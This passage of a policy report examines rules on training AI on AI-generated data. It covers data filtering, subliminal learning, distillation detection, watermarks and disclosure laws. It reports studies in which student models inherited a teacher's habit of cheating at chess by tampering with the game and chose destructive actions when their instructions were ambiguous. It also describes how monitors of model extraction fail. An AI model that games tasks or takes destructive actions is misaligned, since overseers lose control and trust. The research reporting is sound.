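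Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering in models of up to 1 billion parameters. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them during pretraining to push the model away from medical knowledge. The table shows how much the loss on correct exam answers rose in their largest models, compared with a model trained on all the data. A higher number means less medical knowledge.

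| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filter plus suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Under either filter, performance in biology fell about a third as much as in medicine, and with suppression it fell only about a seventh as much. The combined method also made the model's ignorance much more durable than filtering alone did, though still not very durable in absolute terms. Every method therefore weakens the model in neighbouring subjects, which are often valuable. A filter for dangerous virology would probably make a model somewhat worse at helping vaccine researchers.

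There is less evidence about companies' own filters. Rathi and Radford cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic as showing that document filtering is highly effective against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Some commercial filters still target other material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

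All these experiments filtered human and AI text alike, so a rule covering only AI-generated data would have a smaller effect, possibly much smaller.

### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Filtering for content assumes that a dangerous document looks dangerous. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment in these steps:

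1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, which it does thousands of times.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a student on the remaining numbers. The student is a copy of the same original model and never receives the instruction about cats.
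5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher that favored cats generated a million number sequences, and a Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. Nief and colleagues used only 10,000 sequences to raise the share of another Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to about 50%.

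The usual explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. If the student started with the same weights as the teacher, the weight changes that help it match those numbers also tend to give it the teacher's preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds that a trait transfers best when researchers can also induce it by shifting the model's internal activity in one fixed direction. Researchers couldn't induce a preference for raccoons or frogs this way, and students didn't acquire it either.

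An inspector reading the numbers would find no reference to cats. Other kinds of data can also transmit a preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested chemical symbols, worked solutions to school mathematics problems and Python code, all of which resemble ordinary training data more closely than the numbers do. Related preferences tended to rise together, so a student model could also acquire preferences similar to its teacher's.

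### Whether the models must share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between copies of the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If subliminal learning always required a shared base model, it would hardly matter when a developer distils a competitor's model, because the two companies' models start from different weights.

Later work has weakened the condition. A Llama student trained on the Qwen teacher's million sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the question systematically with small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, which had learned from a teacher without it.

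| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually faint. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students also got worse at ordinary text, which a commercial developer would notice.

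On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, is a bigger concern. Tang and colleagues used it to pass a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the signal was less hidden than in the number experiments, because the student received the teacher's probabilities for animal names even though no animal appeared in the text. Removing those names from the calculation sharply reduced the effect. An inspector could in principle check the probabilities, but a rule that covered only text wouldn't require it.

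Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. The preference for wolves, for example, fell from 50% to 13% of answers when they removed the instructions. They also found no effect when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Subliminal learning therefore can't be dismissed as an artefact of LoRA, but nobody has shown that it is strong or reliable in commercial training.

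### A preference is easier to pass on than a skill

A language model can learn to favor cats without new knowledge, since it already has information about cats and only has to mention them more often. A prohibited capability such as expert help with a pathogen, however, requires many precise facts and the ability to combine them correctly.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether skills can pass in the same way. The team taught a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from about 27% to over 95%. This teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the team removed everything about counting letters or spelling. The student, a copy of the original model, trained on the remaining answers and reached 44% accuracy. With a less common training setup for both teacher and student, it reached 60%. When the answers came from a model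 that hadn't been taught to count letters, the student didn't improve.

The original model could already count letters, but badly. To test a skill it lacked entirely, the team invented an arbitrary rule that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule, after which its answers explained 92% of the variation in the results. A student trained on unrelated text with the teacher's probabilities explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student given only the teacher's text learned to reply with four numbers but explained none of the variation.

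The starting model mattered here too. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, about the same as before training. Direct training on counting raised its accuracy to 81%, so it was able to learn the skill.

Behaviour passed on more easily. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found a similar effect with agents that delete things. Training on filtered records from an unsafe teacher raised students' unsafe behaviour by 34 percentage points in one setting, though results varied widely between runs. The students mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions but chose the destructive action when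 their instructions were ambiguous.

This is fairly reassuring about the spread of weapons skills. No experiment here shows a model gaining a body of expert knowledge from unrelated text. A developer that buys answers from a competitor's closed model normally has neither the shared starting point nor the probabilities. The risk is greater when a company trains on its own models' outputs, because it can easily have both. An access rule wouldn't restrict that training, and a content filter would have nothing to remove. The most likely harm is that training strengthens a weak ability the student model already has, or passes on an unwanted behavior.

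O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of documents teach them. A model does not need such facts to use toxic language or be willing to help with harmful requests, and earlier studies found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see racist text to recognise and counter racism.

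### Distillation that leaves an ability behind

Distillation can also help to remove an ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues started with small models that had one wanted and one unwanted ability, such as English and Korean. They suppressed the unwanted ability, then trained a new, randomly initialized student to match the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned English, for example, but not Korean. In the best cases, its lack of Korean was almost as durable as that of a model never trained on any.

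The result depended on the student's initial weights. When the team trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that knew no Korean, the two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable. But the original model retained most of its underlying Korean ability, and further training could quickly bring it back. This fits the work on subliminal learning, where the effect of training on a teacher's outputs also depends heavily on what is already in the student's weights. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a model's answers alone that it has lost an ability.

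Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a partly scrambled copy of the suppressed model. More scrambling made the removal more durable but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method matched perfect data filtering with 60 to 80% of the computation, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The method would help a developer that can't reliably sort trillions of tokens.

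The results were weaker in a more realistic test. The team applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using questions on hazardous biology and computer security. The method made the removal more durable in both fields, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%. The team attributes the drop partly to training on far less text than Google had used.

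Distillation also needs a good teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling a teacher whose developers had suppressed too much removed the unwanted knowledge poorly and damaged general knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that in ordinary distillation, too, a student can match its teacher's main test score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. A developer that distils a model for safety would have to test what the student has lost and what it has kept.

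A total ban would forbid this use of distillation. A source trigger could also discourage it, because a strong model stays above a compute threshold even after its developer suppresses the dangerous knowledge. A capability rule could avoid the problem by exempting outputs from a teacher with that knowledge suppressed, provided the developer tested the student afterwards.

### Why computer security is harder to separate

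Much hazardous biology has its own vocabulary and literature, which is why a blocklist could clear over 90% of documents immediately. Hacking relies much more on ordinary programming. An attacker trying to break into a program and the programmer who maintains it both have to understand how it handles memory, passwords and unexpected input. Rathi and Radford point out that the word "virus" could belong to either biology or computing.

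*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive skills with defensive ones. It matches researching a target with monitoring threats to one's own network, and developing malware with developing security tools. The skills in each pair serve different purposes, but the code and explanations that teach one often teach the other.

*CyberForge* (2026) is an example of how widely the effects of such training can spread. It inserted 1,034 weaknesses into real C and C++ programs, checked automatically that each one worked, and trained student models on other models' attempts at the resulting tasks. Students improved by 3.3 to 14.7 points on a security test in all six pairings of student and teacher. The largest student scored 72.7%, close to its teacher's 74.0%. The students also improved on a second test that used only Go, JavaScript and Python, which the training programs didn't include.

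The *CyberForge* data is meant for defenders, but a model that finds weaknesses for a program's owner can also find them for an intruder. If a content trigger covered this data, companies would lose a good way to train models that repair software. If it didn't, developers could pass on much of the prohibited skill through permitted data. Even if developers removed every document that mentions attacks, a model could still learn a lot about weaknesses from bug reports and corrected code.

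*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need models with offensive skills. On this view, even a filter that worked would be a mistake, because attackers could use models from developers that ignored the rule. The argument is strongest for skills such as finding flaws before criminals do, and weaker for ready-made malware, which most defenders only need to recognise.

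The same paper gives some reason to think a filter could still help a little. Data on complex attacks against real systems is scarce, and labelling malware takes time and expertise. A developer that couldn't use such data might find it harder to train a model for the most advanced attacks. But reinforcement learning on practice systems would leave no document to filter. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of *Deep Ignorance* for computer security, so the case against a filter rests on the overlap between the skills rather than a direct test.

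A model can be very useful to most people without knowing how to make a pathogen more transmissible, but it is hard to imagine a first-rate programming model that knows nothing useful to a hacker. This difference between biology and programming is one of degree, since filtering out medical data also made the models worse at biology.

### Which abilities a content trigger could cover

The table is a judgement based on these experiments, most of which used small models.

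| Ability or tendency | Could a content trigger cover it? | Role of a test on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised facts about dangerous pathogens | Mostly, if the filter also covers human text | A check on the filter |
| Practical help with dangerous laboratory work | Partly, because ordinary biology teaches some of it | Necessary |
| Knowledge of existing malware and attack records | Partly, with exceptions for defenders | Necessary |
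| Finding and exploiting new software flaws | Hardly | The main trigger |
| Tendency to cheat or act destructively | No | Necessary, for both teacher and student |

Chemical weapons probably belong near the first two rows, because much of the knowledge is also specialised, but most of the detailed evidence here comes from biology and medicine.

The tests would need to be designed as carefully as the filters. If a law capped a model's score at 40% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, a model with no biological knowledge could exceed the cap by always picking the longest answer. A model that passed without tools might fail once it could search the web, so officials should test it with the tools its users will have.

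Tests for computer security have a different weakness. They can show that a model is dangerous, but many models would fail simply because they are very good at programming. A law forbidding the release of those models would deprive defenders of some of their most useful tools. Legislators would probably do better to use the test results to decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. This would regulate access to the finished model instead of its training data.

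## Detecting AI-generated data and copied capabilities

Regulators could find evidence of a violation in four places: the provider's service, the training data, the trained model and the developer's records. A provider can see who requested its model's outputs but not what they did with them. Someone examining a finished model can look for signs that it was trained on those outputs but can't see who requested them. People determined to avoid detection can weaken several of these kinds of evidence, so detection will probably be somewhat less accurate than most published figures suggest.

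### Patterns at the provider's service

CNAS sorts a provider's evidence into four kinds. Prompt signals concern what a customer asks for, such as thousands of worked solutions. Identity signals include an account's age and payment method. Network signals show where the account's requests come from. Behavioural signals include request volume, templates that many accounts share, and a sudden switch to a newly released model.

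A single request rarely shows whether someone is copying a model's capabilities. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which many ordinary customers might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

A single account used for distillation can also look ordinary in its request volume. The simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) gives such an account about four sessions a day with 33 requests each, and a heavy legitimate user about five sessions with 25 each. The two differ much more in the rhythm and phrasing of their requests. The researchers assumed these patterns rather than measuring them in real customers.

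Detectors therefore usually examine requests in bulk. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes one that turns each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming questions with batches of past ordinary ones. To score a pair of batches, it adds the average similarity within each and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.7 within the batches and 0.4 between them, the score is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.4. Two batches of the same kind of traffic should score close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the score is higher than nearly all the scores from comparing ordinary batches with each other.

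This method caught every batch that contained only extraction requests and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 94% of batches in which one in 10 requests was for extraction, and 59% of batches in which one in 20 was.

False alarms may be much more common in practice. Liu and colleagues took their ordinary test questions from the same collections as their reference questions, but real customers' interests change from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on real chatbot conversations over 24 weeks and found a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, compared with a target of 1%.

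Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. In 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it, it caught simple campaigns by 50 coordinated accounts in 86 to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none in earlier tests. When an early version of the group monitor raised an alarm, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so its results are good leads but not a complete list.

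The monitor detects that accounts are coordinated, but not why. When Khilar simulated ordinary customers running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the early version raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. The firm in the BLADE Act discussion that tests coding assistants could easily be mistaken for a distiller.

Another problem is that the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those being monitored, a far larger share than a real provider would face. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

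Monitoring works better when a provider can already link some of a campaign's accounts in another way. In a test where the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method could find 96 to 100% of them, but the test assumed that the provider also knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold.

Anthropic relied heavily on such links when it accused three Chinese developers in February. It compared IP addresses and other details of the requests, traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's public product plans. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern of topics, but Anthropic gave no error rate, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

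No provider sees everything, partly because customers can also use Claude or GPT through cloud companies. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts and outputs with the models' developers. The US agencies' September advisory recommends that organisations share more information with each other, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

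Good account records can prove who collected outputs and whether they used false names or broke the terms, but not that anyone trained a model on those outputs. The timing and choice of questions may still show that training was very likely.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are extracting outputs to train a rival model. A detector catches 95% of the extracting accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 475 extracting accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts are extracting outputs.

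This happens because distillers make up only 0.05% of accounts, a fiftieth of the level at which Khilar's detectors stopped working well. The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than the share of distillers caught.

| False-positive rate | Distillers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 475 | About 5,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 475 | About 1,000 | 32% |
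| 0.01% | 475 | About 100 | 83% |

At the highest rate, an automatic ban would cut off more than ten innocent customers for every distiller. An automatic response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a temporary limit on requests or a demand for proof of identity. A fine or sanction should require a person to review the case and find separate evidence.

A second check can make the remaining flags much more reliable. If the provider checked the flagged accounts' payment records, with the same error rates as the detector, 451 distillers and about 25 innocent customers would remain, so about 95% of the remaining flags would be right. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second analysis of the same traffic would probably flag many of the same testing firms again.

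Anthropic already uses some automatic penalties. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of an attack starting. It also charges customers for requests that a safeguard blocks, but only if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. That condition is sensible for a small charge but, as the table shows, wouldn't be enough for a ban. The number of bans also doesn't show how many were correct.

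### Recognising AI text in a dataset

An inspector who has the training data can run it through a detector. Specially trained detectors are the usual tool, but the best general-purpose models can now do this from a simple prompt. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, compared both kinds of detector on over 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One member of the team works for Pangram's developer.

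In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI ones. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would have about a 13% chance of getting all 200 human texts right, so a perfect score on a test this small doesn't show that false positives are extremely rare.

Detectors do worse when a person and a model both worked on a text. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of fully AI-written texts as AI prose, but only 81% of texts in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas. Part of the difficulty is deciding which mixed texts should count as AI prose, since one dataset included edits that changed only about 2% of the words.

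Counting more detector verdicts as AI use leads to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted verdicts of lower confidence. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero disagreed with Pangram about 118 of 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. Nobody knew whether people or AI had written the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was wrong. Both detectors have probably improved since.

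The exemption that a total ban would need for lightly edited human text would put the legal boundary where detectors are weakest. A ban could also depend on who supplied the ideas rather than who wrote the words. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the source of a text's ideas, and Fable 5.2 did so with 97% accuracy. Five other leading closed models recognised only 30% to 80% of cases in which a person had written up a model's ideas in their own words.

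Checking a whole pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens this way would cost about $400 million. The documents averaged 751 words, or about 1,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol could check 1,000 of them for $27. The full set would contain about 15 billion documents of that length.

Checking a random sample of 10,000 documents would be far cheaper, at $270. If 5% of them were AI-written, a detector as good as Gemini would find about 485 of those 500 and wrongly flag about one other document. That would be enough to prove that the full set contained a lot of AI text. But the sample would almost certainly miss a small, dangerous collection. If the full set included 1,000 AI-written answers about pathogens, the chance of the sample containing even one would be less than 0.1%. An inspector would have to search for those by topic.

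The tests covered essays, news, fiction and other prose. Developers also train on a great deal of AI-written code and mathematics, and these accuracy figures don't apply to either.

Detectors can sometimes identify the source model as well. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model they tested was right for more than 35% of the texts from the other eight developers. Even a correct answer wouldn't show how the text got into the dataset. The developer using the dataset might have used false accounts, bought a licence or collected a page somebody else had published.

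### Watermarks and the EU marking duty

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds while its model generates text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a secret rule labels part of the vocabulary "green" at each position, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the rule can detect it by counting the green tokens.

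If half the vocabulary is green at each position, a person who writes 200 tokens should use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 150 green tokens would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. In the paper's example, a passage contained 28 green tokens, while human writing would be expected to contain 9. According to the paper, as few as 25 tokens can be enough to detect the watermark.

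A watermark is better evidence than an AI-text detector's result because the chance of a mistake can be calculated from the watermarking method. Finding a watermark shows that the text came from a model using that method. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since many models don't add one.

A provenance label is simpler. It is attached to a file and records what produced the contents. Training sets usually store plain text, so developers who want to use the label later have to keep it in a separate field.

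Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format so that others can detect them as AI-generated. The grace period for systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 ended on December 2, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a startup with €2 million up to €60,000.

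The duty to mark AI-generated text doesn't stop developers from training on it, but the marks should help those who want to filter it out and would help inspectors enforce a ban. *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026) recommends that the UK consider labels, partly because training on AI-generated content can make models worse. It adds that Article 50 only partly covers AI outputs.

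Some of the gaps matter a lot for training data. The duty doesn't cover assistance with standard editing, or outputs that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A developer that has a model rephrase web pages could argue that the meaning hasn't changed, which might exempt one of the largest sources of synthetic data. Marking also needs to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and AI-generated text published before the duty began will mostly stay unmarked.

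### Traces in the trained model

An inspector may have only the finished model. If the teacher's provider watermarked its output, the student may have learned the watermark's pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and Fernandez, 2024) introduced a test for this. The student becomes slightly more likely to produce the "green" tokens that the watermark favors, and an auditor who knows the rule for selecting those tokens can measure the bias across many predictions.

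"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" reports that, in an open-weight student model, training on watermarked text can be detected with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. A model that had never trained on watermarked text would produce so strong a result less than once in 100,000 tests. This is the most precise evidence an outsider can get from a model, but it is available only if the provider watermarked its outputs before the student's developer collected them.

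The EU duty could make this test more useful but harder to interpret. If more providers comply by watermarking their output, more models trained on that output will carry traces of the watermark. But more watermarked text will also appear on the web, and a model whose developer never queried Claude or GPT could pick up a faint trace from ordinary pages. A court would need to know how strong a trace accidental exposure can leave.

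Without a watermark, an auditor can look for patterns that a student model picked up from its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify the teachers of small models trained to summarise, answer questions and follow instructions. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues, but grammatical patterns, such as often putting two adjectives before a noun, worked better. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes giving the student and several candidate teachers the same inputs and choosing the candidate whose outputs match best. This method always picks a candidate, even if the real teacher isn't among them or the student had no teacher.

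Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They measure how well each version predicts each candidate teacher's answers, using the same loss as in training. Each teacher's score is the drop in loss between the two versions. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.60 on teacher A's answers and from 0.75 to 0.70 on teacher B's. Teacher A scores 0.30 and teacher B scores 0.05, so A is the more likely teacher. Comparing only the later losses would be misleading if one teacher's answers were easier to predict.

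| What the method had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the teacher of 19 experimental students from four candidates | Nearly perfect |
| Choose the teacher of seven publicly released students from ten candidates | All seven correct |
| Decide whether any candidate was the teacher, for an unfamiliar student | 82.9% correct |
| Decide whether any candidate was the teacher, when the real teacher was unfamiliar | 60.5% correct |

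Picking the teacher from a list known to include it is much easier than deciding whether there was a teacher at all, which is the question a regulator would usually face. Guessing would get half of the last two kinds of case right, so 60.5% is poor. When the researchers removed an unfamiliar real teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

The method is also poorly suited to the most controversial cases. It requires an earlier version of the student and the probabilities the student assigns to each token, which outsiders can normally get only for open-weight models. It depends heavily on the teacher's reasoning too. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek R1's final answers, their success rate in identifying it as the teacher fell to zero. Many US developers hide their models' reasoning, so the method would probably work much worse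 on a suspected copy of Claude or GPT than on a student of R1.

Dangerous-capability tests can show that a model has a listed ability, but not which data gave it that ability. Chance can also move a score above or below a legal limit. On a test with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a score of 53% doesn't reliably show that a model exceeds a limit of 50%.

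### Why resemblance is weak proof

Opus 5.5 and the other models that Desai and colleagues tested usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason. For Kimi K3, this fits the accusations by Anthropic and the White House, but two models can come to sound alike in several other ways.

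A model can pick up another model's habits from the web, since a developer that collects recent pages also trains on text from Claude, GPT and many other models. Developers also use the same public datasets that other people made with those models. A student model can also acquire a teacher model's habits indirectly. If R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1, and a third model then learned from R1, the third model might resemble o1 even if its developer had never used an OpenAI account. Rawat and colleagues warn that the candidate teachers in their own study have probably learned from one another in this way.

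Rawat and colleagues found a possible case of models resembling each other without copying. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than other models do, and models trained on o1's answers showed clear traces of this habit. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models showed smaller traces, although the researchers hadn't expected them to have been trained on o1's answers. They treat this signal as a cue, not proof.

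A model's resemblance to its supposed teacher is weaker evidence of distillation if models that weren't distilled from that teacher often resemble it too. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer distilled Claude, and 90% of models distilled from Claude sound like it. If 60% of other recent models also sound like Claude, a resemblance raises the probability only to 60%. If just 5% of them do, it raises the probability to about 95%. Nobody appears to have measured what share of undistilled models trained on today's web sound like Claude.

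Resemblance is also a poor guide to the amount of distillation. Anthropic attributed over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's model was the one that sounded like Claude. Alibaba may have trained the Qwen3.8 models before it could use those exchanges, or used the exchanges to teach programming rather than prose, but a court couldn't tell which from the writing style.

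Similar test scores are not reliable evidence of distillation either. CNAS points out that Chinese models come closer to US models in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but Chinese developers could also have focused limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

### Checking the developer's records

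An inspector with access to a developer's records can settle questions that outsiders can't. A data inventory lists each dataset, its source and the terms on which the developer got it. A generation log records which model wrote each synthetic item, when, through which account and from what prompt. The inspector could compare this log with the model provider's records. If both showed 2 million answers from the same licensed account, the developer probably obtained them properly.

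Records need to be checked. A model usually predicts a text better if it has trained on that text, and Rawat and colleagues note that comparing its predictions with a reference model's makes this signal stronger. An inspector could use this to test whether a model trained on a dataset in the inventory, but passing the test wouldn't show that the inventory was complete.

Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the exact data used between saves. An inspector would load one saved copy, train it on the recorded data and compare the result with the next copy. The two might differ slightly because of rounding on different chips, so the inspector would need to allow some tolerance.

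Suppose the training has 1,000 such segments and the records are false for 20 of them. If the inspector repeats 10 segments chosen at random, the chance of including one with false records is about 18%. With 100 segments, it is about 88%. Repeating a tenth of Olmo 3's 56 days of training would take nearly six days on the same hardware. The inspector would also have to confirm that the last saved copy matched the released model.

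These percentages cover only the sampling, on the assumption that the inspector recognises every false segment. No one appears to have published an error rate for this kind of check on a leading model. If the check worked well, it could prove that the recorded data produced a particular model, which none of the outside tests can do. It wouldn't prove where the data came from, so the inspector would still need the inventory and the provider's records.

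### What each rule would have to prove

| Rule | What officials must prove | Most useful evidence | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | The developer trained on AI-generated data of any kind | The training data, detectors, watermarks and generation logs | Whether edited text counts, and whether accidental web text is exempt |
| Access rule | The developer obtained the outputs improperly | The provider's account, payment and traffic records | Who was behind the accounts, and whether the outputs went into a model |
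| Capability rule | The training passed on a listed ability | The content of the data, and test scores before and after training | Whether other data caused the improvement |

A total ban is the simplest rule to state, but an outsider would struggle to prove a violation from the model alone. Even if an inspector had access to the training data, finding AI text in it would prove very little about what the developer did deliberately, because nearly every recent web dataset contains some.

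If a rule restricts access to a model, the company making the accusation holds the best evidence. It knows whether an account used false details and can show this without examining the student model. But it also has a commercial interest in the outcome, so an independent reviewer should see the underlying records before the government punishes anyone. If the rule covers only the use of outputs for training, officials would also need the developer's records or strong circumstantial evidence of that use.

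Violations of a capability rule are the most complicated to prove. A provider's logs might show that a customer asked thousands of questions about pathogens, but not that a model learned anything from the answers. Checking this would require training the model again without those answers, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. If the answers were used only in post-training, an inspector with the weights saved before that stage could repeat only post-training without the answers and give both versions the same test.

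## Enforcing a limit on developers and across borders

A government can demand training records from a company on its territory and fine the company if they are false. It can do much less to a foreign developer, so the US bills rely on publicity, export controls and asset freezes.

### What developers already have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where the developer must state whether it, or someone working for it, created AI-generated data to train the model and, if so, what kind. The developer must name any models on the market that generated the data, such as Claude, and describe any others, such as its own unreleased models.

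California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires much less disclosure about synthetic data. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) that the law has 12 categories of disclosure and also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. One category is whether the developer used "synthetic data generation", though explaining what the data was for is optional. The law defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This describes artificial patient records better than a chatbot's answers, so a developer could argue that the definition doesn't cover distillation.

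| What a regulator would want to know | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes | Yes, under a narrow definition |
| Which model generated it | Yes, if the model is on the market | Not expressly |
| How much of the training data it made up | No | No |
| Which accounts the developer used, and under what terms | No | Only whether it bought or licensed its datasets |
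| Whether the data taught a listed ability | No | No |

Neither disclosure covers the accounts a developer used, which is the most important omission for an access rule. A developer could truthfully name Claude in its EU summary without revealing that it had used 300 false identities to get access. For a capability rule, the most important omission is the subject of the data, since 1,000 answers about pathogens would look the same as 1,000 about spreadsheets in either disclosure.

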